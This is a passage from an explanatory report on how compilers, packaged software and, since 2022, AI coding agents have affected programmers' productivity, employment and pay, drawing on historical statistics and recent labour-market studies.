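*Beyond Job Displacement* describes the expertise framework as "developed for marginal automation", in which machines take over a limited part of a job, but AI can take over tasks at several levels of difficulty at once. Autor and Thompson expect this in software engineering, where the same tool does the easy part of a senior engineer's job and the hard part of a junior's.

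If a tool takes over easy and hard tasks in equal measure, the average difficulty of the remaining work does not change, and only the number of tasks matters. In Autor and Thompson's comparison of occupations, the loss of a tenth of an occupation's tasks over a decade was associated with about 14 per cent fewer jobs. But in their test based on the routine tasks of 1977, occupations with more tasks to lose did not lose more jobs. We can't infer much from either result about a tool that takes over half of a job's tasks within a few years.

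Bessen's data would not show this kind of change either, because he counted people who used computers at work, and an AI system that completes an assignment alone has no user to count. His theory also assumes that people keep some part of every occupation's work.

The first evidence on AI supports the prediction about pay better than the prediction about jobs. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations with many tasks that AI could do, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. Pay rose where the tasks AI could do were the less skilled ones, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* notes that the rise was slight over the first two and a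 half years.

Autor and Thompson's model predicts lower pay and more jobs in occupations where AI could do the expert tasks. Klein Teeselink and Carey instead found stagnant pay and job losses in these occupations, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). Timing may explain part of the difference, because employers can stop advertising jobs within weeks, while newcomers take years to move into an occupation that has become easier to enter. Demand in these occupations may also be too weak to employ the newcomers.

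In Autor and Thompson's formal model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty. An occupation's pay rises as machines take over its easy tasks, then drops abruptly when they take over its last hard one, because anybody can do the work that remains. Rising pay is therefore poor evidence that a job is safe if software is taking over its easy parts. Employment in the model jumps when pay drops, but only because the model assumes that machines never take over the simplest tasks.

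## Compilers, packaged software and programmers before AI

Better tools had been taking over parts of programmers' work for decades before AI, and for most of that time the number of programmers grew. The United States had several thousand programmers in 1958, about 176,500 in 1970 and 457,000 in 2002. By 2022 the number had fallen to 133,000, but software developers, whose work is closely related, had become far more numerous than programmers ever were.

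### Programming by hand

To computerise a payroll in 1958, a programmer first found out how the company prepared it, often by talking to staff at every level. The programmer then drew a flow chart of the steps, wrote hundreds or thousands of instructions, and ran the program repeatedly to find mistakes. According to Paschell and Willis, the whole job could take from a few months to more than a year.

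The computer could follow only its own numerical code. Each instruction performed one small step, such as fetching a number from memory, and somebody had to keep track of where every number was stored. Some companies employed coding clerks to convert the programmers' instructions into this code, but in many others the programmers did it themselves.

Companies mostly trained their own employees to program, often people from the accounting department. In 1957, beginners earned $3,600 to $5,400 a year (roughly $41,000 to $62,000 in 2025 prices), and the best-paid senior programmers earned about $12,000 (roughly $137,000).

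### FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL

IBM released FORTRAN in 1957. A programmer could write a formula much as a mathematician would, and a compiler translated it into machine instructions. According to *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957), preparing a problem for the computer, rather than running it, made up about two thirds of the cost of most scientific and engineering computing. The paper predicted that FORTRAN would cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

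The evidence was a single job. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found and corrected the faulty statement, and the program then ran correctly. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of debugging. On that estimate, and assuming eight-hour days, FORTRAN made the coding about six times faster.

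Backus and colleagues warned that one example, chosen by the people who built the system, is seldom a good measure. But later opinion was consistent with their example. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, reported in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

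FORTRAN programs also ran about as fast as hand-written ones. Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, later recalled that earlier systems of this kind had saved programmers' time but slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten. That wasn't worthwhile when a large computer rented for at least $25,000 a month. FORTRAN's speed made it practical for scientists and engineers to write their own programs, which opened programming to many more people (EBSCO's *IBM Develops the FORTRAN Computer Language*).

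A committee of computer makers and users designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960. It made programs that handled business records easier to write, as FORTRAN had done for programs that calculated formulas. Programmers described each record, such as an employee's name, hours and rate of pay, and wrote instructions in something close to English. They no longer had to deal with how a particular machine stored and moved the data, but still had to work out the procedure step by step.

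SQL, which IBM researchers developed in the 1970s, also removed the need to write out much of the procedure. Someone who wants a list of every employee who worked overtime in March describes the list, and the database software determines which files to search and in what order. IBM's designers hoped that accountants and engineers would use SQL without a programmer's help.

### Buying programs instead of writing them

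Compilers reduced the work of writing each program, whereas packaged software let customers avoid writing one. Suppose 100 companies each need a payroll program that takes a programmer a year to write. If a software company spends ten programmer-years on a more general program and sells it to all of them, it replaces 100 programmer-years of work with ten. Brooks likewise wrote that using *n* copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. He called the growth of this mass market "the most profound long-run trend in software engineering".

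In the 1950s and 1960s, studies repeatedly found that companies resisted packaged software because they thought their payroll and stock control too unusual for a standard program. By the 1980s they were buying such programs in large numbers, although the programs had changed little. Brooks attributed this to the falling price of computers. A company that had paid $2 million for a machine in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for its own payroll program. A company that paid $50,000 in the 1980s could not, so it changed its payroll procedures to suit the package.

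Libraries apply the same idea to parts of programs. Programmers were already keeping files of tested routines in 1958, and programmers now can use existing code to sort a list or draw a chart.

Offshoring, which is not automation, also reduced American programming work. From the 1990s onwards, companies sent more and more of it to India and other lower-wage countries. A detailed specification is easy to send abroad, but deciding what should be in it usually takes many conversations with the customer. Offshoring therefore threatened people who only wrote code more than those who also designed the software. The job counts do not show how many American jobs were lost to offshoring.

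### What forecasters expected

Paschell and Willis thought programmers' prospects were very good through the early 1960s and expected their numbers to keep growing in the long run. They noted that libraries and "automatic programming", the term then for using compilers, had already removed some of the routine work. They thought wider use of these tools might reduce the need for some types of programmer and raise the qualifications required of others.

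Sixteen years later the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asked seven computer manufacturers and 132 organisations that used computers what they expected. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) reported that the manufacturers generally forecast lower demand for programmers. One expected programming languages for managers to take work from even the most skilled programmers. Another described programs that could write simpler programs. A dissenter said that somebody would still have to design the overall system. The manufacturers had a commercial reason to hope for fewer programmers, because the wages of computer staff were a large part of the cost of owning a computer.

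Critchlow and colleagues were more cautious. They expected programming jobs to keep growing, but more slowly, as simpler languages let users "by-pass programmers" and packages reduced the work further. They projected that the number of programmers would rise by 42 per cent during the 1970s, to 250,000, about twice as fast as total employment. They projected 61 per cent growth for systems analysts, who worked out what a computer system should do.

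The cautious forecast was closer to what happened. Between 1970 and 2002, the number of programmers grew by about 160%, while total employment grew by about 75%. The two counts used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

Managers began to do some of their own programming, mainly with spreadsheets. By 1986, according to Brooks, people were routinely using spreadsheets and simple databases for large numbers of jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program. Many of them could not write a conventional program. They took over work that programmers might have done, but programmers found more than enough other work.

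### Programmers and software developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers and software developers separately. If a hospital wants patients to book appointments online, a developer finds out what the staff need, decides what should happen when a patient cancels, and designs the system. A programmer turns the design into code, tests it and fixes the errors. But the duties overlap, and programmers in some businesses also do design work, according to the bureau's *Computer Programmers*.

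The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. The first programmer figures come from the BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. Those for 2008 come from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions, and those for 2019 and 2022 from *Computer Programmers Salary* on WageDex, a website that republishes BLS data. The developer columns cover people who write applications, whom the BLS called software engineers in 2008, but not developers of systems software such as operating systems.

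| Year | Programmers | Median pay | Application developers | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 457,000 | | | |
| 2003 | 432,000 | $61,340 | | |
| 2008 | 394,000 | $69,620 | 494,000 | $85,430 |
| 2011 | 320,000 | | | |
| 2017 | 248,000 | $82,240 | | |
| 2018 | | | 903,000 | $103,620 |
| 2019 | 200,000 | $86,550 | | |
| 2022 | 133,000 | $97,800 | | |

The number of programmers probably peaked around 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. It fell by 10 per cent between 2002 and 2004, barely changed from 2006 to 2008, and then fell again. A third of the jobs disappeared between 2019 and 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT was released, and the number kept falling at about the same pace, to 92,000 in May 2025.

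Programmers' pay kept up with inflation even as their numbers fell. Between 2003 and 2022 their median pay rose by 59 per cent, the same as consumer prices. Drafters' pay had also kept up with inflation while their jobs disappeared. Developers did better. In 2008 the median application developer earned 23 per cent more than the median programmer. By May 2025 the median for all software developers was $135,980, which was 35 per cent more than for programmers.

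Some programming jobs may have been relabelled rather than lost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* included programming websites among the tasks a programmer might do. The May 2011 edition left websites out of the definition and described programmers as working "from specifications drawn up by software developers or other individuals". The number of programmers counted fell by 19 per cent between 2008 and 2011, partly because of the recession and perhaps partly because of this change.

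The BLS has not estimated how many jobs were relabelled. The number of programmer jobs fell by about 147,000 between 2008 and 2017, and the number of application developer jobs rose by about 409,000 between 2008 and 2018, so relabelling could explain all of the fall but only about a third of the rise. The two groups together grew by about 30 per cent, while total employment grew by about 7 per cent.

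The rest of the programmers' loss probably came from developers writing more of their own code, much as engineers took over drawing from drafters. The two jobs also overlap more than the old titles suggest. The programmer of 1958, who interviewed staff and planned the whole payroll system, would probably be called a developer today.

### Brooks's argument about the limits of tools

Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, such as deciding what information a payroll system needs and how its rules fit together. Accidental (meaning incidental) difficulties come from the tools, such as tracking memory locations or waiting hours for a test result.

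He thought the essential part would stay hard. A physicist can hope that a complicated phenomenon has a simple explanation, but a payroll program must follow tax rules and company customs that different people invented at different times, and better design cannot simplify them. Customers rarely know exactly what they want until they have tried a version, and they ask for changes once it works.

The great improvements of the past had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages such as FORTRAN hid the details of the machine. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once and gave programmers answers in seconds. The gains from such improvements are limited because the essential work remains, however good the tool.

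| Share of the work that is accidental | Largest possible gain from removing all of it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Brooks predicted that no single development would make programming ten times as productive within a decade. A tenfold gain would require nine tenths of programmers' remaining work to be accidental, meaning caused by their tools rather than by the problem itself, and he doubted that it was. He did think that many improvements together could bring a tenfold gain, and he especially recommended buying packaged software, because the buyer avoids the essential work too.

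The arithmetic is sound, but Brooks based his figure on his judgement as an experienced manager, not on measurements of how programmers spent their time. The ceiling also applies only to tools that leave the essential work to people. Brooks did not expect a tenfold gain from the AI of his day. He thought expert systems, programs that followed rules drawn from human specialists, could usefully pass the best programmers' knowledge on to inexperienced ones. But he expected little from speech recognition, because the hard part of building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". A coding agent that turns a vague request into a design does some of the deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) still argue, much as Brooks did, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that AI speeds up writing software but not deciding what to build or delivering it.

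Brooks's argument implied that programming would remain only partly automated, so the number of programmers would depend on how much demand for software grew.

### Why people wanted so much more software

Cheaper programming was only one reason for the growth, as computers also became cheaper and more common. The United States had about 1,000 computer systems in early 1958 and more than 100,000 computers by 1974. A medium-sized system cost about $250,000 in 1958, and by 1974 a small computer could cost less than $25,000. Brooks calculated that computer performance for the price had risen a millionfold over 30 years, or roughly tenfold every five years. Switching to high-level languages raised programmers' productivity about fivefold in total.

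Cheaper programming alone could not have cut a large office's computing costs by much. Paschell and Willis reported that a company with one large computer might employ 10 to 30 programmers or more. If it had 20, each earning $6,000 a year, their pay would come to $120,000, against at least $300,000 in rent for the machine. Making the programmers five times as productive would cut the combined cost by only 23 per cent, and the break-even elasticity, at which the number of programmers stays the same, would be about 6. In scientific computing, where preparation was two thirds of the cost, it would be about 2.1. Most offices would have needed fewer programmers if computers had stayed as expensive.

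Cheap computers also made new uses possible. In 1958 companies mostly wanted computers for payroll, billing and stock records. By 1974 airlines were taking reservations on computer terminals, and manufacturers expected supermarkets to put terminals at the checkout. Those uses would not have been practical on the machines of 1958, however much companies saved on programmers' wages.

The history of programming is therefore weaker evidence about the demand elasticity of software than it first looks. Suppose that people use 20 times as many programs as before compilers and that each takes a fifth as much labour, so the number of programmers has quadrupled. Suppose also that programming used to be two thirds of the cost, and that computing, the other third, has become 100 times cheaper.

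| What explains the twentyfold growth | Implied demand elasticity |
|---|---|
| Cheaper programming alone | 3.9 |
| Cheaper programming and cheaper computers | 1.5 |
| Both, plus new uses that would have doubled demand at the old prices | 1.2 |

Anyone who ignored the effect of computers themselves on programming jobs would badly overestimate how many jobs another tool that only made programming cheaper would create. This matters for the current dispute over how much more software people will want if AI makes it cheaper to write.

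The causes are also hard to separate in real data, because cheap computers helped make programming cheaper. Once machine time cost little, it was worth using languages that were easier to write in but produced slower programs. Sales figures are a poor guide to jobs, because a software company needs hardly any more programmers to sell a million more copies of a finished program. Programmers' employment depends on how many new programs, and changes to old ones, customers will pay for.

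## Coding agents and software jobs since 2022

Coding agents have greatly increased how much code developers write but have increased the number of finished programs much less. The number of Americans who write software for a living is still growing, but at about a fifth of its earlier rate. Employers have cut back mostly on hiring beginners, and economists disagree about how much of that AI has caused.

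A developer who uses a coding agent describes a feature or pastes in an error report. The agent reads the project's files, writes the change, runs the tests and fixes whatever fails. By the end of 2026, agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions. Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly.

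AI companies use their own tools more heavily than most firms do, so these shares are not typical. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code alone accounted for over 5 per cent of public contributions by early 2026 on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their projects. The true share is probably higher, because developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

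### More code and a few more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 as they adopted three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, which spread in 2025, write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Autonomous agents work alone on a whole assignment and return a set of changes for someone to review.

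Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work they would have done anyway. The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week of the previous year, and compared how the two developers' output changed. They chose matches from the previous year because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

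The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for review, and a release is a version published for users.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
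| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | +30% |

With interactive agents alone, developers changed more than eight times as many lines of code but published only a fifth more releases. The last column is only a rough total because it adds three effects that come from different developers in different years. The autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves.

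These figures quantify Brooks's argument that the work a tool leaves to people limits the gain. After code is written, people still have to check it, review it and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of these stages to the autocomplete results and estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between code and the human effort at each later stage, so extra code does little to replace that effort. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if people did all the later work as before. Interactive agents raised releases by more than that, probably because they also do some of the later work.

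The study's averages also don't represent the typical professional. Commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers who adopted interactive agents, but by 62 per cent among the most active. The averages overstate the rise in total output because they give a weekend hobbyist the same weight as a full-time engineer.

Some of the measured gain could still come from people adopting tools at the start of a busy period. The researchers checked this with two products that contain no AI. There was no lasting rise in commits after developers bought a GitHub subscription, but commits rose by 23 per cent after they adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, most of the 109 per cent rise for interactive agents would remain. The evidence on releases is weaker. It covers only developers who had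 published something in the weeks before adoption, and the gain was 29 per cent for Claude Code but close to zero for two rival products.

Earlier evidence on agents was mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive. The tools have improved a lot since. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues' coding data end in March 2026, so their figures probably understate the effect of current agents.

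### New apps without more users

More software is reaching the public. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on the Google Play Store had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

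Demirer and colleagues found that use of new apps did not increase on any of the stores, as measured by the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

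The extra apps may be worse, or people may simply not have found them yet. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. App stores are also a small part of the software business. About a third of American coders work for firms that design computer systems for other organisations, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026). If agents let a hospital order a booking system it could not previously afford, no app store would record the sale.

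### Employment growth among coders

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, defined coders as people in occupations that require a lot of programming, based on an official database of job skills and their own check on software developers. The group includes developers, programmers, web developers and database administrators. In 2022 it had more than 5.7 million people, or 3.7 per cent of American employment. Because it includes both programmers and developers, changing a job's title from one to the other has little effect on the total.

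The table shows average annual employment growth before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coders in all industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Coders in industries where over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Coders in all other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Private employment as a whole | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Coders' share of all jobs used to grow quickly and is now growing slowly, if at all. Most of the slowdown occurred in software and computer services, where the number of coders has stopped growing.

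Those industries could have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders each industry would have if coders had stayed the same proportion of its staff. Suppose a bank with 1,000 employees, 100 of them coders, grows to 1,050 employees. At the old proportion it would have 105 coders. If it has only 102, something has reduced its demand for coders in particular.

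Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already growing about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than this benchmark, and since then it has grown about 4 points a year more slowly. The study's main result is this additional slowdown of roughly 3 points a year, which adds up to about 500,000 fewer jobs over three years.

Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. The number of coders did not fall, and many people who would have become coders found other work, some of it in occupations that now use coding skills. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created elsewhere. Some firms may have hired less because they expected AI to make their staff more productive, before it had done so.

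The researchers checked their method on bank tellers between 1980 and 2012 and found that the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of bank jobs. The method therefore detects a loss that isn't visible in the stable number of tellers. The researchers also ran the main test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no clear slowdown in most versions of the test.

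The timing is harder to interpret. Most of the gap between coders and the benchmark opened from the middle of 2024, which would fit an effect of AI if firms took a year or two to respond. But a statistical test for changes in the trend puts the change in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. With narrower or wider definitions of a coder, most estimates still show a slowdown, but about half are no longer statistically significant.

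### Workers aged 22 to 25

Older developers have largely escaped the slowdown. The evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, a measure of how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

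From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed groups therefore have 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

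Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures monthly, reports a similar pattern among software developers, with large declines among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

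Firms have mainly reduced hiring, as telephone companies did in the 1930s. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in barely exposed ones. Over the same period, a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups of occupations.

The effect on jobs also seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work through a task with the AI. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 per cent weaker in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. Working with the AI had no clear connection to young workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. They suggest that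 AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and manuals, which is most of what beginners have, more easily than knowledge from experience.

The 19 per cent figure is a gap between two groups, so it overstates the number of jobs lost. If a graduate cannot find work as a developer and becomes a health aide, the exposed group loses a worker and the less exposed group gains one. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent, although employment grew in every older age group.

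Crane and Soto converted an earlier version of this gap into roughly 475,000 jobs, close to their own estimate of 500,000 for coders. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the first figure covers young workers in all exposed occupations and treats the whole gap as lost jobs, while the second covers coders of every age.

### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They give three main reasons for caution.

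The first concerns education. The occupations most exposed to AI employ many graduates, and employers may have become less keen on new graduates because the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, which was only weakly significant. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because formal education teaches the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces best. The researchers therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range.

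The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Many of their workers could work from home, and during the pandemic young people's employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones. It then fell by about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic boom, returning the two groups to their earlier relative position by November 2022, and the other 17 came after that. In its notes on the figures, the lab says that with the fullest set of statistical controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier part.

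The payroll sample also differs from national surveys, with too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. The table compares it with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. For each, the table shows how much faster or slower employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

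| Gap in percentage points | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap for all sectors is small enough to be due to chance. The Census Bureau also changed its population estimates for 2024, which may explain part of the difference between the sources. Without the survey's population weights, the national gap is −4.7 points. In professional, information and financial services, where many software developers work, the two sources agree closely. The payroll evidence is therefore more convincing for software than for the whole economy.

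Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report another weakness in their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. When they compare workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of the firm's overall hiring, the estimates point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data.

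### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found no effect of AI on total employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes work by the Budget Lab at Yale that found little relationship between AI exposure and employment in the monthly household survey. A follow-up study that allowed for other differences between occupations also found little relationship. Eckhardt and Goldschlag reached a similar conclusion in 2025. These findings are compatible with the payroll evidence, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up only 7.4 per cent of the payroll sample, so a large fall in their employment would barely change the total.

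A more serious objection comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same difference between younger and older workers. It was no larger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI caused the difference, it should have been largest at the firms that used AI most. But employees may use AI even at firms that don't encourage it, which would weaken the comparison.

American evidence on firms points the other way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The adopting firms may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not identify which firms in their own sample used AI, because ADP removes firms' names. But they found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about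 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most.

Remote work is another possible cause, since beginners are harder to train when they are not in the office. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and the two teams defined juniors differently.

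### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Higher rates make new projects more expensive to fund, and software companies had depended heavily on low rates. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at about 18 points, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on software companies.

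Over-hiring during the pandemic better explains the slump in the technology industry as a whole. Crane and Soto found that employment in the industries with the most coders grew by 3.8 per cent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 per cent a year from early 2020 to October 2022, and has fallen by about 1 per cent a year since. Employment is now about where they would expect it, given how fast these industries grew before the pandemic and how much other fast-growing industries slowed.

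This explanation accounts for the drop in jobs at software companies, but not for why coders now make up a smaller share of staff than their earlier growth would suggest, unless firms had over-hired coders in particular. It also doesn't explain the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs outside technology, such as customer service. The employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

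A change in tax law also made software more expensive to develop. Starting in 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. One study that Crane and Soto cite found that the change reduced research spending, while another, with a broader sample, found no fall in companies' internal research. Coder employment also slowed relative to the benchmark in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less, which is some evidence against taxes as the main cause.

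These causes could also have worked together, since a company with less money to spend has more reason to test whether an agent can do the work of its next junior hire.

### Job postings and pay

Openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto. They stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by early 2026. Nearly all of the fall therefore came before coding agents were in common use, which suggests that interest rates and over-hiring were the main causes.

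The recovery has mostly helped experienced workers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings had risen 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20 per cent. If listings had halved before that, a 15 per cent rise would leave them more than 40 per cent below their old level.

Demand at technology companies looks weaker. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and on American hiring. The two reports cover different employers, so both could be right. Crane and Soto also found that coder employment was still growing outside the software industry. Postings are an increasingly poor guide to hiring, because AI makes it easy for employers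 to write advertisements for jobs they do not seriously intend to fill.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that the unemployment rate for new graduates of all kinds reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. It thinks AI may be partly responsible.

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022, but if firms employ fewer beginners, who earn less, the average could hold steady even as pay falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking separately at people who stayed in the same job and people who had just started one. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear connection with AI exposure.

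Young software developers were a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, possibly because firms cut back most on their lowest-paid hires. The difference had narrowed by mid-2026. The payroll figures also leave out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, so a fall in those payments would not appear in the data.

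### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoffs are worse evidence of AI's effect on jobs than reduced hiring, though they attract more attention. The most widely quoted layoff figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the cuts that employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in the United States in November 2026, up 71 per cent from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 28 per cent of these cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and the employers blaming AI now include insurers and makers of consumer goods as well as technology companies.

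From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That was 21 per cent of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than a year earlier. Yet announced cuts of all kinds were 41 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025, and employers planned to hire more people. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month, so the cuts blamed on AI amount to around 1 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals over the period.

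The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's abilities did not change that much in a month. A few large companies probably account for most of the jump, and some plans for cuts extend over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

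The count relies on the reasons employers give, which nobody checks. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is reorganising around AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support employers' explanations. Some of the announcements are surely accurate, but it is impossible to tell how many from the total.

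Even accurate layoff figures would miss most of AI's effect on software jobs if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs are expensive. The company pays severance, damages morale and loses people who know its systems well enough to use AI effectively, and it may have to hire again later. It can usually avoid this by waiting for people to leave and not replacing all of them. If 12 developers leave a team of 100 each year and the company replaces only four of them, the team is down to 76 after three years. A count of layoffs would include none of the 24 lost jobs.

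## Which conditions from the earlier cases hold for coding agents

Four years of data cannot show whether coding agents will eventually add or remove software jobs, because the older cases ran for decades. Six conditions explain most of the differences among those cases: how strongly demand responded to lower prices, whether people kept part of the work, whether machines took over the easy tasks or the hard ones, who else became able to do the work, whether the new demand lasted, and how fast the change came compared with normal staff turnover. The judgements in the table are rough, and the brackets show how the number of jobs changed.

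| Occupation | Demand response | Automation | Tasks lost | Who took over work | New demand lasted | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
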